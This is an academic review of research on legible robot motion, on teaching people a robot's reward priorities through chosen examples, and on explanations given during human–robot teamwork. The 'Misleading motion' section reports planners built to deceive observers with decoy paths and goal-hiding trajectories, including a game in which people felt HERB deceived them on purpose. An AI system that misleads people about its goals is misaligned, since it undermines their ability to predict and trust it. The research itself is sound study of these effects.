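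Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* applies the same calculation to a robot's fingers, which open less than they need to on the way to a small object. The planner also has to exaggerate in a different direction for each viewpoint, because a swing that is obvious from across the table may be hard to see from beside the robot. If something hides part of the path, the planner exaggerates only the part the person can see.

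### Limiting the exaggeration

The score by itself sets no sensible limit on the bending. The cost so far is the same for both cups and cancels out of the formula, so the imagined observer judges only which cup the movement suits better, not whether it makes sense for either. If the hand in the example travelled 20 units to the right, the formula would give the right cup a probability of 99.7%, but a real person would suspect that the robot was broken or had another goal.

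Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the planner raise the score only while the total cost of the path stays below a limit, β. They call the paths within this limit a trust region, because the formula reliably describes real observers only there. The name does not refer to people's trust in the robot. In the example, a limit of 5.5 on path length would allow the one-unit sidestep but not a two-unit one, which makes the path 6.12 units long.

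### What observers inferred

In Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a 7-point scale. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal and received a score that rewarded early correct answers. They averaged 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one, where guessing at random would have given 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

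HERB did not fit the pattern for predictability, since people found its legible path at least as expected as its direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula needs the observer's idea of efficient motion as an input, and observers may not agree on what is efficient for a robot they have never seen move.

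The second experiment tested the limit on exaggeration. People watched a video of a dot heading to one of two goals and, again, stopped it when they knew the goal. The experiment used seven paths, from the predictable path up to one with a cost limit of 320, and yielded 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off, where Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall. However, people who saw the most exaggerated path tended either to answer at once or to wait until the end, so it is hard to tell from their answers how they understood the middle of it.

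In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then named the goal. They were more accurate and more confident with a limit of 40 than with either the predictable path or a limit of 320. With the limit of 320, they were also significantly more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. A robot that exaggerates its motion too much can therefore make an observer doubt that it is heading for any of the expected goals.

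### Working alongside a legible robot

People who watch a video have no other task, but Dragan also reports a study in which 18 people prepared tea orders with HERB in the same room. The robot reached for one of the coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person experienced legible motion, predictable motion and the motion of an ordinary planner that only avoids collisions.

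When the possible cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the type of motion made no difference when the cups were further apart. The time to complete an order did not fall significantly. In the videos, some people started early but then looked back at the robot to check their guess, which may explain why.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. Participants trusted the robot significantly less when it used the ordinary planner, but their trust did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. The comparison put the ordinary planner at a disadvantage, because Dragan chose the least legible of several paths it had produced. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, and some called it direct or efficient,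 although it took a longer path. They seem to have judged a movement natural once it had helped them.

More recent work uses legible motion to show what a robot has inferred about the person. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right one, so they have to keep steering. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the robot favour movements that would be much more likely if the person wanted the inferred object than if they wanted the other one. The robot recalculates which movements to favour at every moment because it can't plan a whole path in advance while the person is steering.

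Twenty people first tried the system in a simulation that paused halfway through each trial. They correctly identified the robot's guess in 54% of trials with standard assistance, barely better than chance, compared with 96% with medium legibility and 99% with high legibility. Some people found the robot too assertive at the high setting, and participants on average rated the collaboration no better than at the medium setting.

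Liu and colleagues then had 15 people use a joystick to guide a real robot arm to one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance, their joystick effort fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra time may be acceptable to someone who finds a joystick tiring, but less so on a production line. They did not test cases where the robot was confident about the wrong box. A clear movement in the wrong direction should be easier to notice, but the mistake could be harder to correct because this robot takes more control as its confidence grows.

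### Destination or passing side

A person walking towards a robot in a corridor can usually see where it is going, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a laboratory hallway two metres wide, meeting a wheeled robot head-on each time. They compared five ways of controlling the robot. One used motion to make the robot's destination clear, which added little because the efficient path down a corridor already does this. Another signalled a passing side picked at random. Two more signalled a side but adapted it to the person's movements, and the last included no deliberate signal.

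The researchers measured how early the person and robot were on course to pass each other with comfortable clearance, in seconds before the closest point of each encounter. The average was 0.08 seconds with the destination signal, 0.28 with no signal, and between 1.2 and 1.6 with the three passing-side signals. People rated the two adaptive robots at about 5.7 for competence on a 9-point scale, and the robot that signalled its destination at about 4.6. However, their ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between robots.

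Goyal and colleagues added the timing measure after the main analysis, so it was exploratory. The adaptive robots also did more of the avoiding, so some of their advantage may have come from getting out of the way. Even with the random-side robot, which passed on the customary side only about half the time and ignored the person's preference, encounters resolved earlier than with the destination signal or no signal.

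Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. This group met three of the robots, and their ratings of the three did not differ significantly, but their movements did. They had comfortable clearance 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point with the two adaptive robots, and 0.81 seconds before it with the robot that gave no signal. A questionnaire alone would have missed this effect, since people can evidently respond to a robot's motion without forming, or at least reporting, a different opinion of the robot.

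### Clutter and other signals

A real workbench holds more than two objects. *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) had 40 people watch in person as robot arms reached for objects on a table that held either five or twenty. Two legible planners worked about equally well with five objects. With twenty, people's guesses were much further from the true object under both planners, although the one that steered the hand away from neighbouring objects did better. Many participants found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother movements or straight lines. *Legibot* (2024) tested a planner for mobile service robots and found its paths significantly more legible than those of a standard planner, but still not highly legible.

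Researchers have also looked for ways to adjust the amount of exaggeration to the situation. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) generated robot paths with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into new examples of what it has learned. A setting runs from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for the most predictable, to 1 for the most legible. In simulated reaching tasks, the paths changed smoothly with the setting and always reached the target. Shi and colleagues measured legibility only with formulas and left tests with people to future work. Given how differently people expected HERB to move, those tests could give considerably different results.

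When a robot can use words, they tend to be much clearer than movement. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were correct. Body movements such as leaning into a turn raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, spoken phrases to 82% and written ones to 88%. The movements did not increase people's confidence in their answers or their trust in the robot. The comparison gave words an advantage, because the phrases named the next action and nobody had optimised the movements for legibility. Even so, it suggests that motion is most useful where a robot cannot easily speak or display text.

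### Goals without trade-offs

Legible motion helps an observer identify the robot's goal from a few options, such as one cup or the other, or left or right. This inference assumes that the robot's costs are known, whereas in the mud example the destination was known and the cost of mud had to be inferred. One short movement is rarely enough to infer both the goal and the costs, so a legible reach reveals little about the robot's trade-offs.

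The swing may mislead people about the robot's priorities. Suppose the robot takes a path 9% longer than necessary only to make clear that it is fetching the cup on the right, and its objective has no term for the laptop beside the cup on the left. If the laptop's owner already knows which cup the robot is fetching, they could reasonably conclude that it is taking the longer path to keep away from the laptop.

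Dragan and Srinivasa questioned five people about HERB, and two gave answers that hint at this reading. Both expected the robot to reach around from the side because of the other object on the table. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock the object over, and the other thought a robot would be more careful than a person. Five people are too few to show how common such expectations are. But if a person expects a careful robot to take the curved path, a robot that takes it for another reason will look careful. The planner may even do the opposite of what that person expects. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path runs much closer to an obstacle than the predictable one, because this makes the goal clearer.

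### Misleading motion

A planner that can steer an observer towards the correct conclusion can also steer them towards a wrong one. If the hand in the example first moves one unit to the left, the observer's probability for the right cup falls to 0.23. The hand can still go on to the right cup, but its path is 33% longer than the direct one. Misleading the observer takes a longer path than informing them here, because the hand has to come back.

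Dragan adapted the legibility formula to produce three kinds of deceptive motion. The robot could head for a decoy, alternate between the goals, or keep both equally likely for as long as possible. In an online study with 313 usable responses, the decoy misled people most. It also misled people in videos of HERB's arm, where some explained the evidence away. One thought the arm had jerked to one side to adjust itself before moving to the other.

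Twelve people then played a game against HERB in person, trying to grab a bottle before the robot reached it. After one deceptive reach, they rated the robot a better opponent and less trustworthy. Seven thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that makes a robot's goal clear to friendly observers while hiding it from hostile ones, for uses such as military operations and games. The paper defines illegibility as one minus the legibility score. The planner can keep the robot out of a hostile observer's sight, but sometimes staying in view and heading for a decoy works better.

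People can also feel deceived by a robot that takes no account of what they might think. In Dragan's tea study, one participant complained that the robot using the ordinary planner, which works this way, "tricked me", and another thought it had its own agenda.

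## Examples chosen to reveal the robot's priorities

A robot can inform an observer by picking the situations in which the observer sees it and acting in each one as it normally would. In well-chosen situations, its ordinary choices show trade-offs it really makes. This conveys reward weights better than exaggerating its path to be legible, because the extra length can look like a priority the robot does not have.

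*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for self-driving cars. A car changing lanes on an empty road does much the same thing whether it puts speed or safety first. If another car is in the way, it has to either speed up and cut in or brake and merge behind. A passenger who sees which it does learns something about how it weighs speed against safety. Huang and colleagues imagine a training phase in which new users watch a few such examples before they ride. Users should then be able to anticipate what the car will do on roads they have not seen, but they do not need to be able to write down its weights.

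*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people demonstrate a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it, and that standard inverse reinforcement learning programs learn better from the teaching demonstrations. In machine teaching, a program uses a model of how the learner learns to search for the examples that will bring the learner closest to the right answer. Huang and colleagues, and later Michael Lee's group at Carnegie Mellon University, used machine teaching to teach task priorities, such as how to weigh speed against distance from other cars, but neither group tried to teach a moral value.

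### Modelling an imperfect observer

To choose examples, the program has to predict what a person will conclude from each one. Huang and colleagues assume that the person reasons by inverse planning over many candidate sets of weights.

The simplest observer to model is one who reasons exactly. This observer works out the best path under each candidate set of weights and rules out every candidate whose best path differs from the car's actual path, even by a few centimetres. Huang and colleagues' program found a road situation in which every candidate would have produced a slightly different path, so this observer could identify the true weights from that one example.

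Real passengers cannot measure paths to the centimetre, so Huang and colleagues relaxed the model in two ways. In one version, the observer still rules candidates out, but only when the path a candidate would have produced is further from the observed path than some tolerance. In the other, the observer never rules anything out, and a candidate becomes less likely the further its path is from the observed one:

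P(observed path | weights) ∝ exp(−λ × distance between the observed path and the best path under those weights)

The number λ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance.

In this made-up example, a car cuts in close ahead of another, and the observer is considering three sets of weights. A car with aggressive weights would do exactly this. A car with moderate weights would also cut in but leave a little more room, so its path would be 1 metre from the observed path on average. A car with cautious weights would merge behind, 12 metres away. The table shows what each observer would believe afterwards, with a tolerance of 2 metres and λ at 0.5.

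| Candidate weights | Distance from the observed path | Exact observer | Observer with a tolerance | Observer who never rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (true) | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Moderate | 1 m | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cautious | 12 m | 0 | 0 | less than 0.01 |

The exact observer has nothing left to learn, while the other two still need an example that separates aggressive from moderate.

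The distances in the table are Euclidean, meaning the average gap between the two paths over time. This models people who confuse paths that look alike. Huang and colleagues also tried a reward-based distance, which is the reward a car with the candidate weights would lose by driving the observed path instead of its own best one. This models people who confuse paths that score almost equally well, however different they look. With the strategy-based distance, two paths count as identical if they use the same manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and as infinitely far apart if they do not. Ruling candidates out and making them less likely then have the same effect, so Huang and colleagues had five approximate models to test instead of six.

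### Choosing the examples one at a time

Searching every possible set of examples would take too long, so the program chooses greedily. It picks the situation that most raises the probability the modelled observer assigns to the true weights, then repeats this with the observer's updated beliefs. For the observer in the table with a tolerance, a good second example would be a gap so tight that only the aggressive car would take it. The program stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would help.

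If observers start with all candidates equally likely and use each example to rule some out, this greedy shortcut is guaranteed to find a set of examples close to the best possible one. The guarantee holds because an example eliminates the same candidates whenever the observer sees it, so saving it for later can never make it eliminate more.

Huang and colleagues chose the tolerance and λ without fitting them to data from people. They reasoned that a real person would need several examples, so for each model they picked the setting that produced the largest number of distinct examples while still teaching the modelled observer something. The five models were therefore informed guesses about human learners, and the driving study was the first test of them.

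### The driving study

The simulated highway had three lanes and one other car, whose position and speed varied across 21,216 situations. The self-driving car weighed five features: distance from the other car, acceleration, change from its starting speed, turning, and distance from its goal. Its weights made it fairly willing to get close to the other car. Most situations revealed nothing about the car's priorities, but the informative ones fell into three classes, each with two possible strategies. When merging, the car could go ahead of or behind a car in the next lane. When there was a car in front, it could follow or overtake. When it was being tailgated, it could speed up or change lanes.

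Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched examples chosen for the exact observer or for one of the five approximate ones. In each of six new situations, they then picked which of four paths best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score rose by the confidence rating for a correct answer and fell by it for a wrong one.

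Only one of the five approximate models, the one that rules out candidates by Euclidean distance, taught people significantly better than exact inference. The other four did about as well as exact inference, even though they showed people more examples. Across all the conditions, the number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.03). Huang and colleagues chose the best of the five after seeing the scores and before comparing it with exact inference, which probably overstates its advantage somewhat.

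For comparison, another 28 people who passed the attention check received no teaching and watched the car in eight random situations, as a passenger might. People taught with the best model scored higher than this group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The single example chosen for an exact observer seemed to teach people less than the eight random situations did.

The answers also showed that people tended to overgeneralize from the strategy they had seen, which none of the models had predicted. People did well on a test if they had already seen the car use the strategy being tested, but those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than people who had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car cut in tended to conclude that it always does, when they could have used the size of the gap to work out when it would hold back.

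Huang and colleagues therefore added a coverage rule, which made the program show any missing strategies once further examples stopped adding much. They tested it with 53 more people. The best model with coverage gave the highest scores and was the only method that significantly beat random situations, unlike the same model without coverage or random examples that covered every strategy. The result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and Huang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. It is still plausible that designers who want passengers to understand a car that cuts in should also show them a gap where it doesn't, because this advice follows from the mistakes people made.

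### Examples that contradict expectations

What an example teaches also depends on what the person expected to see. Lee, Admoni and Simmons based the method in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) on this idea. Someone who has just watched the delivery robot go around some mud may expect it to take an even longer detour next time, so the most useful example is one where the robot goes straight through the mud.

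Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's path with alternatives that change one action and then continue optimally. Some of these alternatives make no sense under any weights, such as a robot that avoids mud and then walks through it, and a person would never have expected them. The 2022 method instead samples weights the person might currently have in mind. For every situation it could show, it plans the path that each sampled set of weights would produce and compares it with the path the robot would actually take. It then shows the situation that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights, updates its estimate of the person's beliefs, and repeats until no example would add anything.

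Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested the method online with 216 people, four of whom they later excluded as outliers. Participants learned three grid games in which a robot delivered a package, crossed two types of tile with different penalties, or could fetch a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each later step. Coloured shapes represented mud and the skateboard so that people could not rely on common sense. After five to seven demonstrations of a game, participants drew the path they expected the robot to take in six new layouts.

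The researchers graded a layout as easier when more of the beliefs a typical learner might still hold would lead to the right answer. The grading worked well. Participants got 86% of the easy layouts right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

The contrasting examples made no significant difference overall. Compared with examples chosen using one-action alternatives, they raised accuracy on hard layouts from 37% to 44% and lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. People also reported more mental effort. In their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues say that people understood the concepts taught later better and those taught earlier worse, and suggest that the lessons may have moved on too fast. The 2022 experiment did not measure this directly, because it grouped tests by difficulty rather than by when people had learned each concept. A surprising example helps people only if they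 work out the reason for it, and the 2022 method did not check whether they had.

### Checking what the person has learned

The 2024 method adds that check. It keeps a running estimate of the person's beliefs using a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about the weights the person has in mind, each with its own probability. After a demonstration, guesses that fit it keep their probability, and the others lose more the worse they fit. Test answers also update the estimate, because a wrong path indicates which weights the person may be using. If an answer contradicts nearly every guess, the program starts a new collection.

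Each lesson covers one part of the reward function, such as the upper and lower limits on the penalty for mud. The person sees demonstrations, then predicts the robot's path in a new layout. If they get it wrong, they see the right answer and a simpler demonstration aimed at that mistake, then take another test. If they fail again, the tests continue, with feedback, until they succeed.

Lee and colleagues compared three versions of their method with 204 people, 68 in each group, using the delivery and skateboard games. One group saw only demonstrations, which the program chose in advance by reasoning about what people would probably expect. A second group also took tests with feedback, and a third got the full method, which added remedial lessons. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group. The main measure, regret in the paths people predicted, averaged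 0.42 in the demonstrations-only group and 0.24 with the full method, a 43% reduction. The group with tests but no remedial lessons averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

Most of the gain came from the skateboard game, where the robot's choice depends on two distances. Suppose, in a simplified version, that walking costs 1 point a step, riding costs half a point a step, and the skateboard is two steps behind the robot. If the goal is six steps ahead, walking costs 6 points. Fetching the skateboard costs 7: 2 to walk back, 1 to pick it up and 4 to ride eight steps. If the goal is twelve steps ahead, walking costs 12 points and fetching the skateboard costs 10. A person who has seen only the longer trip could easily expect the robot to fetch the skateboard every time, much as Huang and colleagues' participants expected the car always to cut in.

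The three groups rated their own understanding about equally, although the group taught with the full method made much better predictions than the group that only watched. In the skateboard game, people who took tests without remedial lessons found the teaching more frustrating and confusing than people who took no tests did, and several asked for more demonstrations.

Later work also tailors examples to the learner. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) describes a program that estimates what a user currently believes about the reward function and picks the demonstrations most likely to align that belief with the best behaviour.

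### Numbers, demonstrations and what people take from them

Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, tried telling people the weights directly, using the same two games. Some participants saw the weights as numbers and a bar chart, which stayed on screen while they made their predictions. Others had the full method, and a third group had both. The table combines these results with those of the earlier comparison. For scale, one wasted step in the delivery game carries a penalty of about 0.21.

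| What people received | Average regret, delivery | Average regret, skateboard |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Full method with remedial lessons | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Full method and the weights as numbers | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| The weights as numbers only | 0.25 | 1.07 |

People who received only the numbers made the worst predictions in both games, although they found the experience less frustrating and confusing than people who had lessons did. Someone who knows the penalty for a step on foot and on a skateboard still has to do the planning, a difficulty that Lee, Admoni and Simmons had anticipated in 2022. Lee notes, however, that Sanneman and Shah found numbers more effective than demonstrations in two other tasks, where the demonstrations were picked by a different method. The better format probably depends on how hard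 the planning is.

Lee also asked participants in the earlier comparison to guess the weights at the end of each game. Nearly half got the signs wrong, mistaking something the robot avoids for something it seeks, or the reverse. Even with the full method, 28 of 68 people made this mistake in the delivery game. Yet when the same group predicted the robot's paths in that game, their average regret was less than one wasted step. Lee concludes that people probably do not do inverse reinforcement learning as the models describe, and may partly copy the patterns they have seen.

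*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) offers some contrary evidence. In this study, 39 people learned the same two games. Some had to explain their predictions in writing, and others had to correct a wrong path and explain the error. Neither exercise significantly improved predictions, immediately or a day or so later, though the groups were small. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations of their predictions, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and trade-offs, and only two referred mainly to earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about costs tended to predict better.

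The two findings are compatible if people grasp a trade-off roughly without being able to put it into numbers. Or having to explain an answer may make people think about the trade-off more than they otherwise would. Understanding the trade-off matters when circumstances change, because someone who has only memorised that the robot goes round yellow squares cannot say what it will do when the way round is twice as long.

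### Revealing choices during the task

A robot at work cannot pick from thousands of prepared situations, but it can influence which ones come up. In most research on this, the robot does so to learn about the person. In *Planning with Critical Decision Points*, Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues (2024) had a robot play hide-and-seek against an opponent who might use any of several hiding strategies. A critical decision point is a place where those strategies would lead to different next moves, unlike a critical state, where the choice of action matters much more than usual. The robot drove the hider towards such a point and then kept out of sight, so that the hider resumed its plan and revealed its strategy. This helped the robot catch the hider sooner than exploring at random or just chasing did. The hiders were either simulated or researchers steering a second robot, so the experiment does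 not show how an unprepared person would react.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cooking, with 30 possible recipes. The robot takes on steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves the person with the steps that set the recipes apart. When the person puts kale in the pan rather than the salad bowl, the robot learns that they are making stew. The method identified the recipe earlier and more accurately than rival methods. It assumes the person never switches recipes halfway through. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) uses a similar approach for people whose goals do change.

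The same calculation could use the robot's possible reward weights in place of the person's possible goals. Suppose the coffee robot has two cups to deliver, in either order, and only one of the routes passes the laptop. It could take that route first, before the owner leaves the room, so that the owner sees how close it gets to the laptop. None of the hide-and-seek or cooking experiments tested whether people learn a robot's priorities this way.

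A robot's questions can also reveal what it has learned. A robot learning someone's preferences may show them a few behaviours and ask which they like best. According to *Here's What I've Learned* (2022), questions that help the robot learn efficiently can seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering them. The robots in that study chose questions that gave them useful information and also showed the person what they had learned so far. In simulations, online surveys and in-person studies, these robots learned as fast as robots that chose questions based only on their own uncertainty.

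### Three assumptions behind the teaching

These teaching methods assume that the person already knows which features count. Huang and colleagues leave agreeing on features to future work, and Lee's group told participants the features at the start of every game. Outside the laboratory, a passenger who sees a car brake and merge behind a lorry might conclude that it keeps its distance from all traffic, or that it gives way to large vehicles. If the car's reward function has no term for size, the teaching program cannot represent the second belief. It would treat the lesson as complete while the passenger still expected the car to cut in front of anything small. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may use a richer set of features than the models allow.

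The methods also assume that every demonstration shows the robot's best behaviour. Designers can check this in a training phase, but not for everything the robot does afterwards. If a faulty sensor once made the aggressive car in the earlier example brake and merge behind, an observer who rules candidates out would discard the true weights for good. An observer who only judges candidates less likely could recover after seeing a few more cut-ins. When this second observer uses reward-based distance, the model is mathematically the same as one engineers use for demonstrators who make mistakes, so it can allow for errors by the robot as well as by the person. However, reward-based distance was the least successful of the three measures at choosing examples for real people.

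Finally, what a person learns from the examples holds only while the robot's reward function stays the same. After a software update or further learning by the robot, everything the person has seen is evidence about the old weights. Lee and colleagues' program can reset its model of a person when their answers stop making sense, but that only corrects the program's estimate of what the person believes. The person would still need to find out that the robot had changed. The 2022 method could help, because the person now expects behavior that fits the old weights. If an update has made a car more cautious, the most useful example shows it passing up a gap in traffic that it would have taken before.

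## Explanations given during the work

A robot that can speak or display text can also explain itself while it works, so its teammate gets new information when the weights change. Most experiments on these explanations concern task priorities, and one concerns only the robot's ability. None tests whether people come to understand a moral value.

### The Scout Exploration Game

In Yuan and colleagues' Scout Exploration Game, a person acts as commander to three simulated robot scouts. The commander knows what the mission should achieve but can't explore the terrain or steer the scouts, which move on their own without being told what matters most. The scouts have to find a safe path across a 20-by-20 board of tiles, from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite corner. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close. On the way, the scouts can save time, explore more of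 the map, collect gold bricks or investigate suspicious devices.

These goals compete, so the commander receives a weight for each. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven sets of weights. Four had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one valued everything except the gold. Each participant got a set at random, so the weights were instructions rather than the participant's own values. The game therefore can't show how people respond when a robot neglects something they care about.

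The scouts begin with 25% on each goal. In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. After a rejection, it updates its estimate and takes a new route without asking again, so the commander can't steer it by rejecting routes until the right one comes up.

When the commander accepts a route towards a half-explored device, the scouts put more weight on investigating devices and less on the other goals. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them through these answers. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, so the scouts compare the commander's combination with the other seven and adjust their weights a little further.

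The scouts always propose the routes that are best under their current weights. A learning program would normally ask about what it is least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues thought such questions would make the scouts look unreliable and obscure what they had learned. If all three proposed routes ignore suspicious devices, a commander whose mission is to investigate them can see that the scouts have misunderstood the mission's priorities.

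### What the scouts learned and what people understood

The experiment compared three groups of 45 students. The scouts ran the same program in every group, and only the text beside their proposals differed. The agreement scores in the table are Kendall coefficients, each comparing two rankings of the goals.

| Group | Text with each proposed route | Average playing time | Agreement between the scouts' weights and the true weights | Did people get better at estimating the scouts' weights? |
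|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Which route the scout proposes | 20.8 minutes | 0.2 | No |
| Brief explanations | The route's main benefit, such as saving time | 22.5 minutes | 0.4 | Yes |
| Full explanations | The benefit, its cost to other goals, and how the scouts' weights are changing | 32.3 minutes | 0.5 | Yes, and they were the most accurate |

Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.5 means that the scouts put about 4.5 of the six pairs of goals in the right order on average, and 0.2 means about 3.6, compared with 3 for guessing. The groups with explanations were ahead by a quarter of the way through the game and stayed ahead. Since the scouts' program was the same throughout, the explanations must have worked by changing which routes people accepted. Full explanations did not do significantly better than brief ones here.

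After about 15 rounds, people who saw only proposals were no better at estimating the scouts' weights than at the start. From halfway through the game, people given full explanations were significantly more accurate than either other group. People given brief explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw only proposals, but only at the end.

The result for proposals alone doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which people inferred a dot's goal from its path, because those observers watched one agent with one goal at a time. The commander had to follow three scouts with four goals and shifting weights, on a map where a single route could save time and also pass some gold. Watching robots may not be enough to infer their values in live work like this.

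Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the extra detail helped people but not the scouts. The commander may have been too busy to use the detail to give better answers. The answers may also have been too coarse to convey it. For example, a commander who knows that the scouts give time a weight of 60% will probably reject the same route as one who knows only that they favour time.

People's estimates may have improved partly because they assumed that the scouts had learned the assigned weights, rather than because they understood the scouts better. A commander who set the sliders to match the assigned weights would get a score equal to the scouts' own agreement with those weights, which was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Scores would therefore rise with explanation even if commanders read nothing about the scouts' weights. This assumption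 can't easily account for the gap between brief and full explanations, because the scouts learned about equally well in those two groups.

The full-explanation group also played ten minutes longer than the brief-explanation group, and its explanations nearly stated the answer to the slider question. A scout might explain that it put saving time above exploration and resources, and a participant could copy that order straight onto the sliders. Unlike participants in the teaching studies, nobody had to predict a scout's route on a new map. Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 people who failed attention checks and then 13 with outlying results, so ordinary users may vary more than these groups did.

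### Trust in the scouts

Every five rounds, participants rated how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to do harm. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them even without an explanation.

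Increases and decreases in individual trust could also have cancelled out in the average. Commanders should trust the scouts less after learning from an explanation that the scouts have the wrong weights, and more after learning that the weights are right. Average trust might therefore have stayed the same even if explanations had calibrated trust perfectly. To detect this, researchers would have to compare each person's trust with how well the scouts were serving that person's mission at the time.

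Questionnaires may miss some changes in trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave people a second task to do while they supervised a mobile robot. An explanation affected people's trust in the robot's behaviour at first, but this effect faded over several trials. The second task revealed changes in trust that people did not report in the survey.

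### Ways to describe a reward function

The scouts' full explanations described a trade-off in words, which is one of several options. Sanneman and Shah distinguish several kinds of information about a reward function. For the coffee robot, designers could state every weight, list only the features that count most, or group features under a broader heading such as "fragile things". They could also show examples of the robot's choices, or break down the reward for one choice into the points a route gains for speed and for clearance.

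Sanneman and Shah compared ways of explaining a reward function in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When the function had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Stating the reward information directly worked at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Grouping features helped people understand the function more than any other method except stating the information directly. In complex cases, people also reported a lower workload with grouped features and rated them more favourably.

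Direct information did well here, but Lee found that people who received only the weights made the worst predictions in two grid games. The results may differ partly because the studies tested people differently. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) analysed four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches a robot's and found two components, feature alignment (agreement about which features count and how much) and policy alignment (agreement about what to do). A list of weights directly supplies feature alignment, but Lee tested policy alignment by scoring people on the paths they predicted.

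Showing people decomposed rewards alone has had mixed success. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 non-experts tried to understand a program playing a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the program predicted for each of its options. Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the program is responding to, and a third group saw both. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than people given no explanation.

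### How much detail to include

A person with work to do can't study every weight, so designers have to decide what to leave out. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a problem in information theory. Their method looks for the grouping of features that maximizes:

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

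X is the features of a situation, Y is the reward, and Z is the group in which the explanation places the situation. I(Y; Z) is how many bits of information the groups give about the reward. I(X; Z) is how many bits they give about the features, which measures the explanation's complexity. A higher β penalizes complexity more.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses four equally common kinds of ground. It loses 3 points for crossing mud or puddles and 1 point for crossing gravel or sand. An explanation that names all four kinds carries 2 bits about the ground, but only 1 bit about the reward, since there are only two possible penalties. With β at 0.25, it scores 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. An explanation that mentions only wet and dry ground carries 1 bit about the ground and still carries the full 1 bit about the reward, so it scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

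Most groupings do lose some accuracy. If the penalty was 3.2 points for mud and 2.8 for puddles, a person who had learned that the penalty for wet ground was about 3 would be wrong by 0.2 each time. Sanneman and colleagues call this error "distortion".

Researchers tested explanations with different amounts of complexity and distortion in a navigation task and a coloured-sample collection task. In both, people had a higher workload with more complex explanations and understood the features less well with more distorted ones. They also made worse judgments about what to do when explanations were more distorted, but only in the navigation task. The diagrams of the groups were more complicated in the colour task, so people may have struggled to read them.

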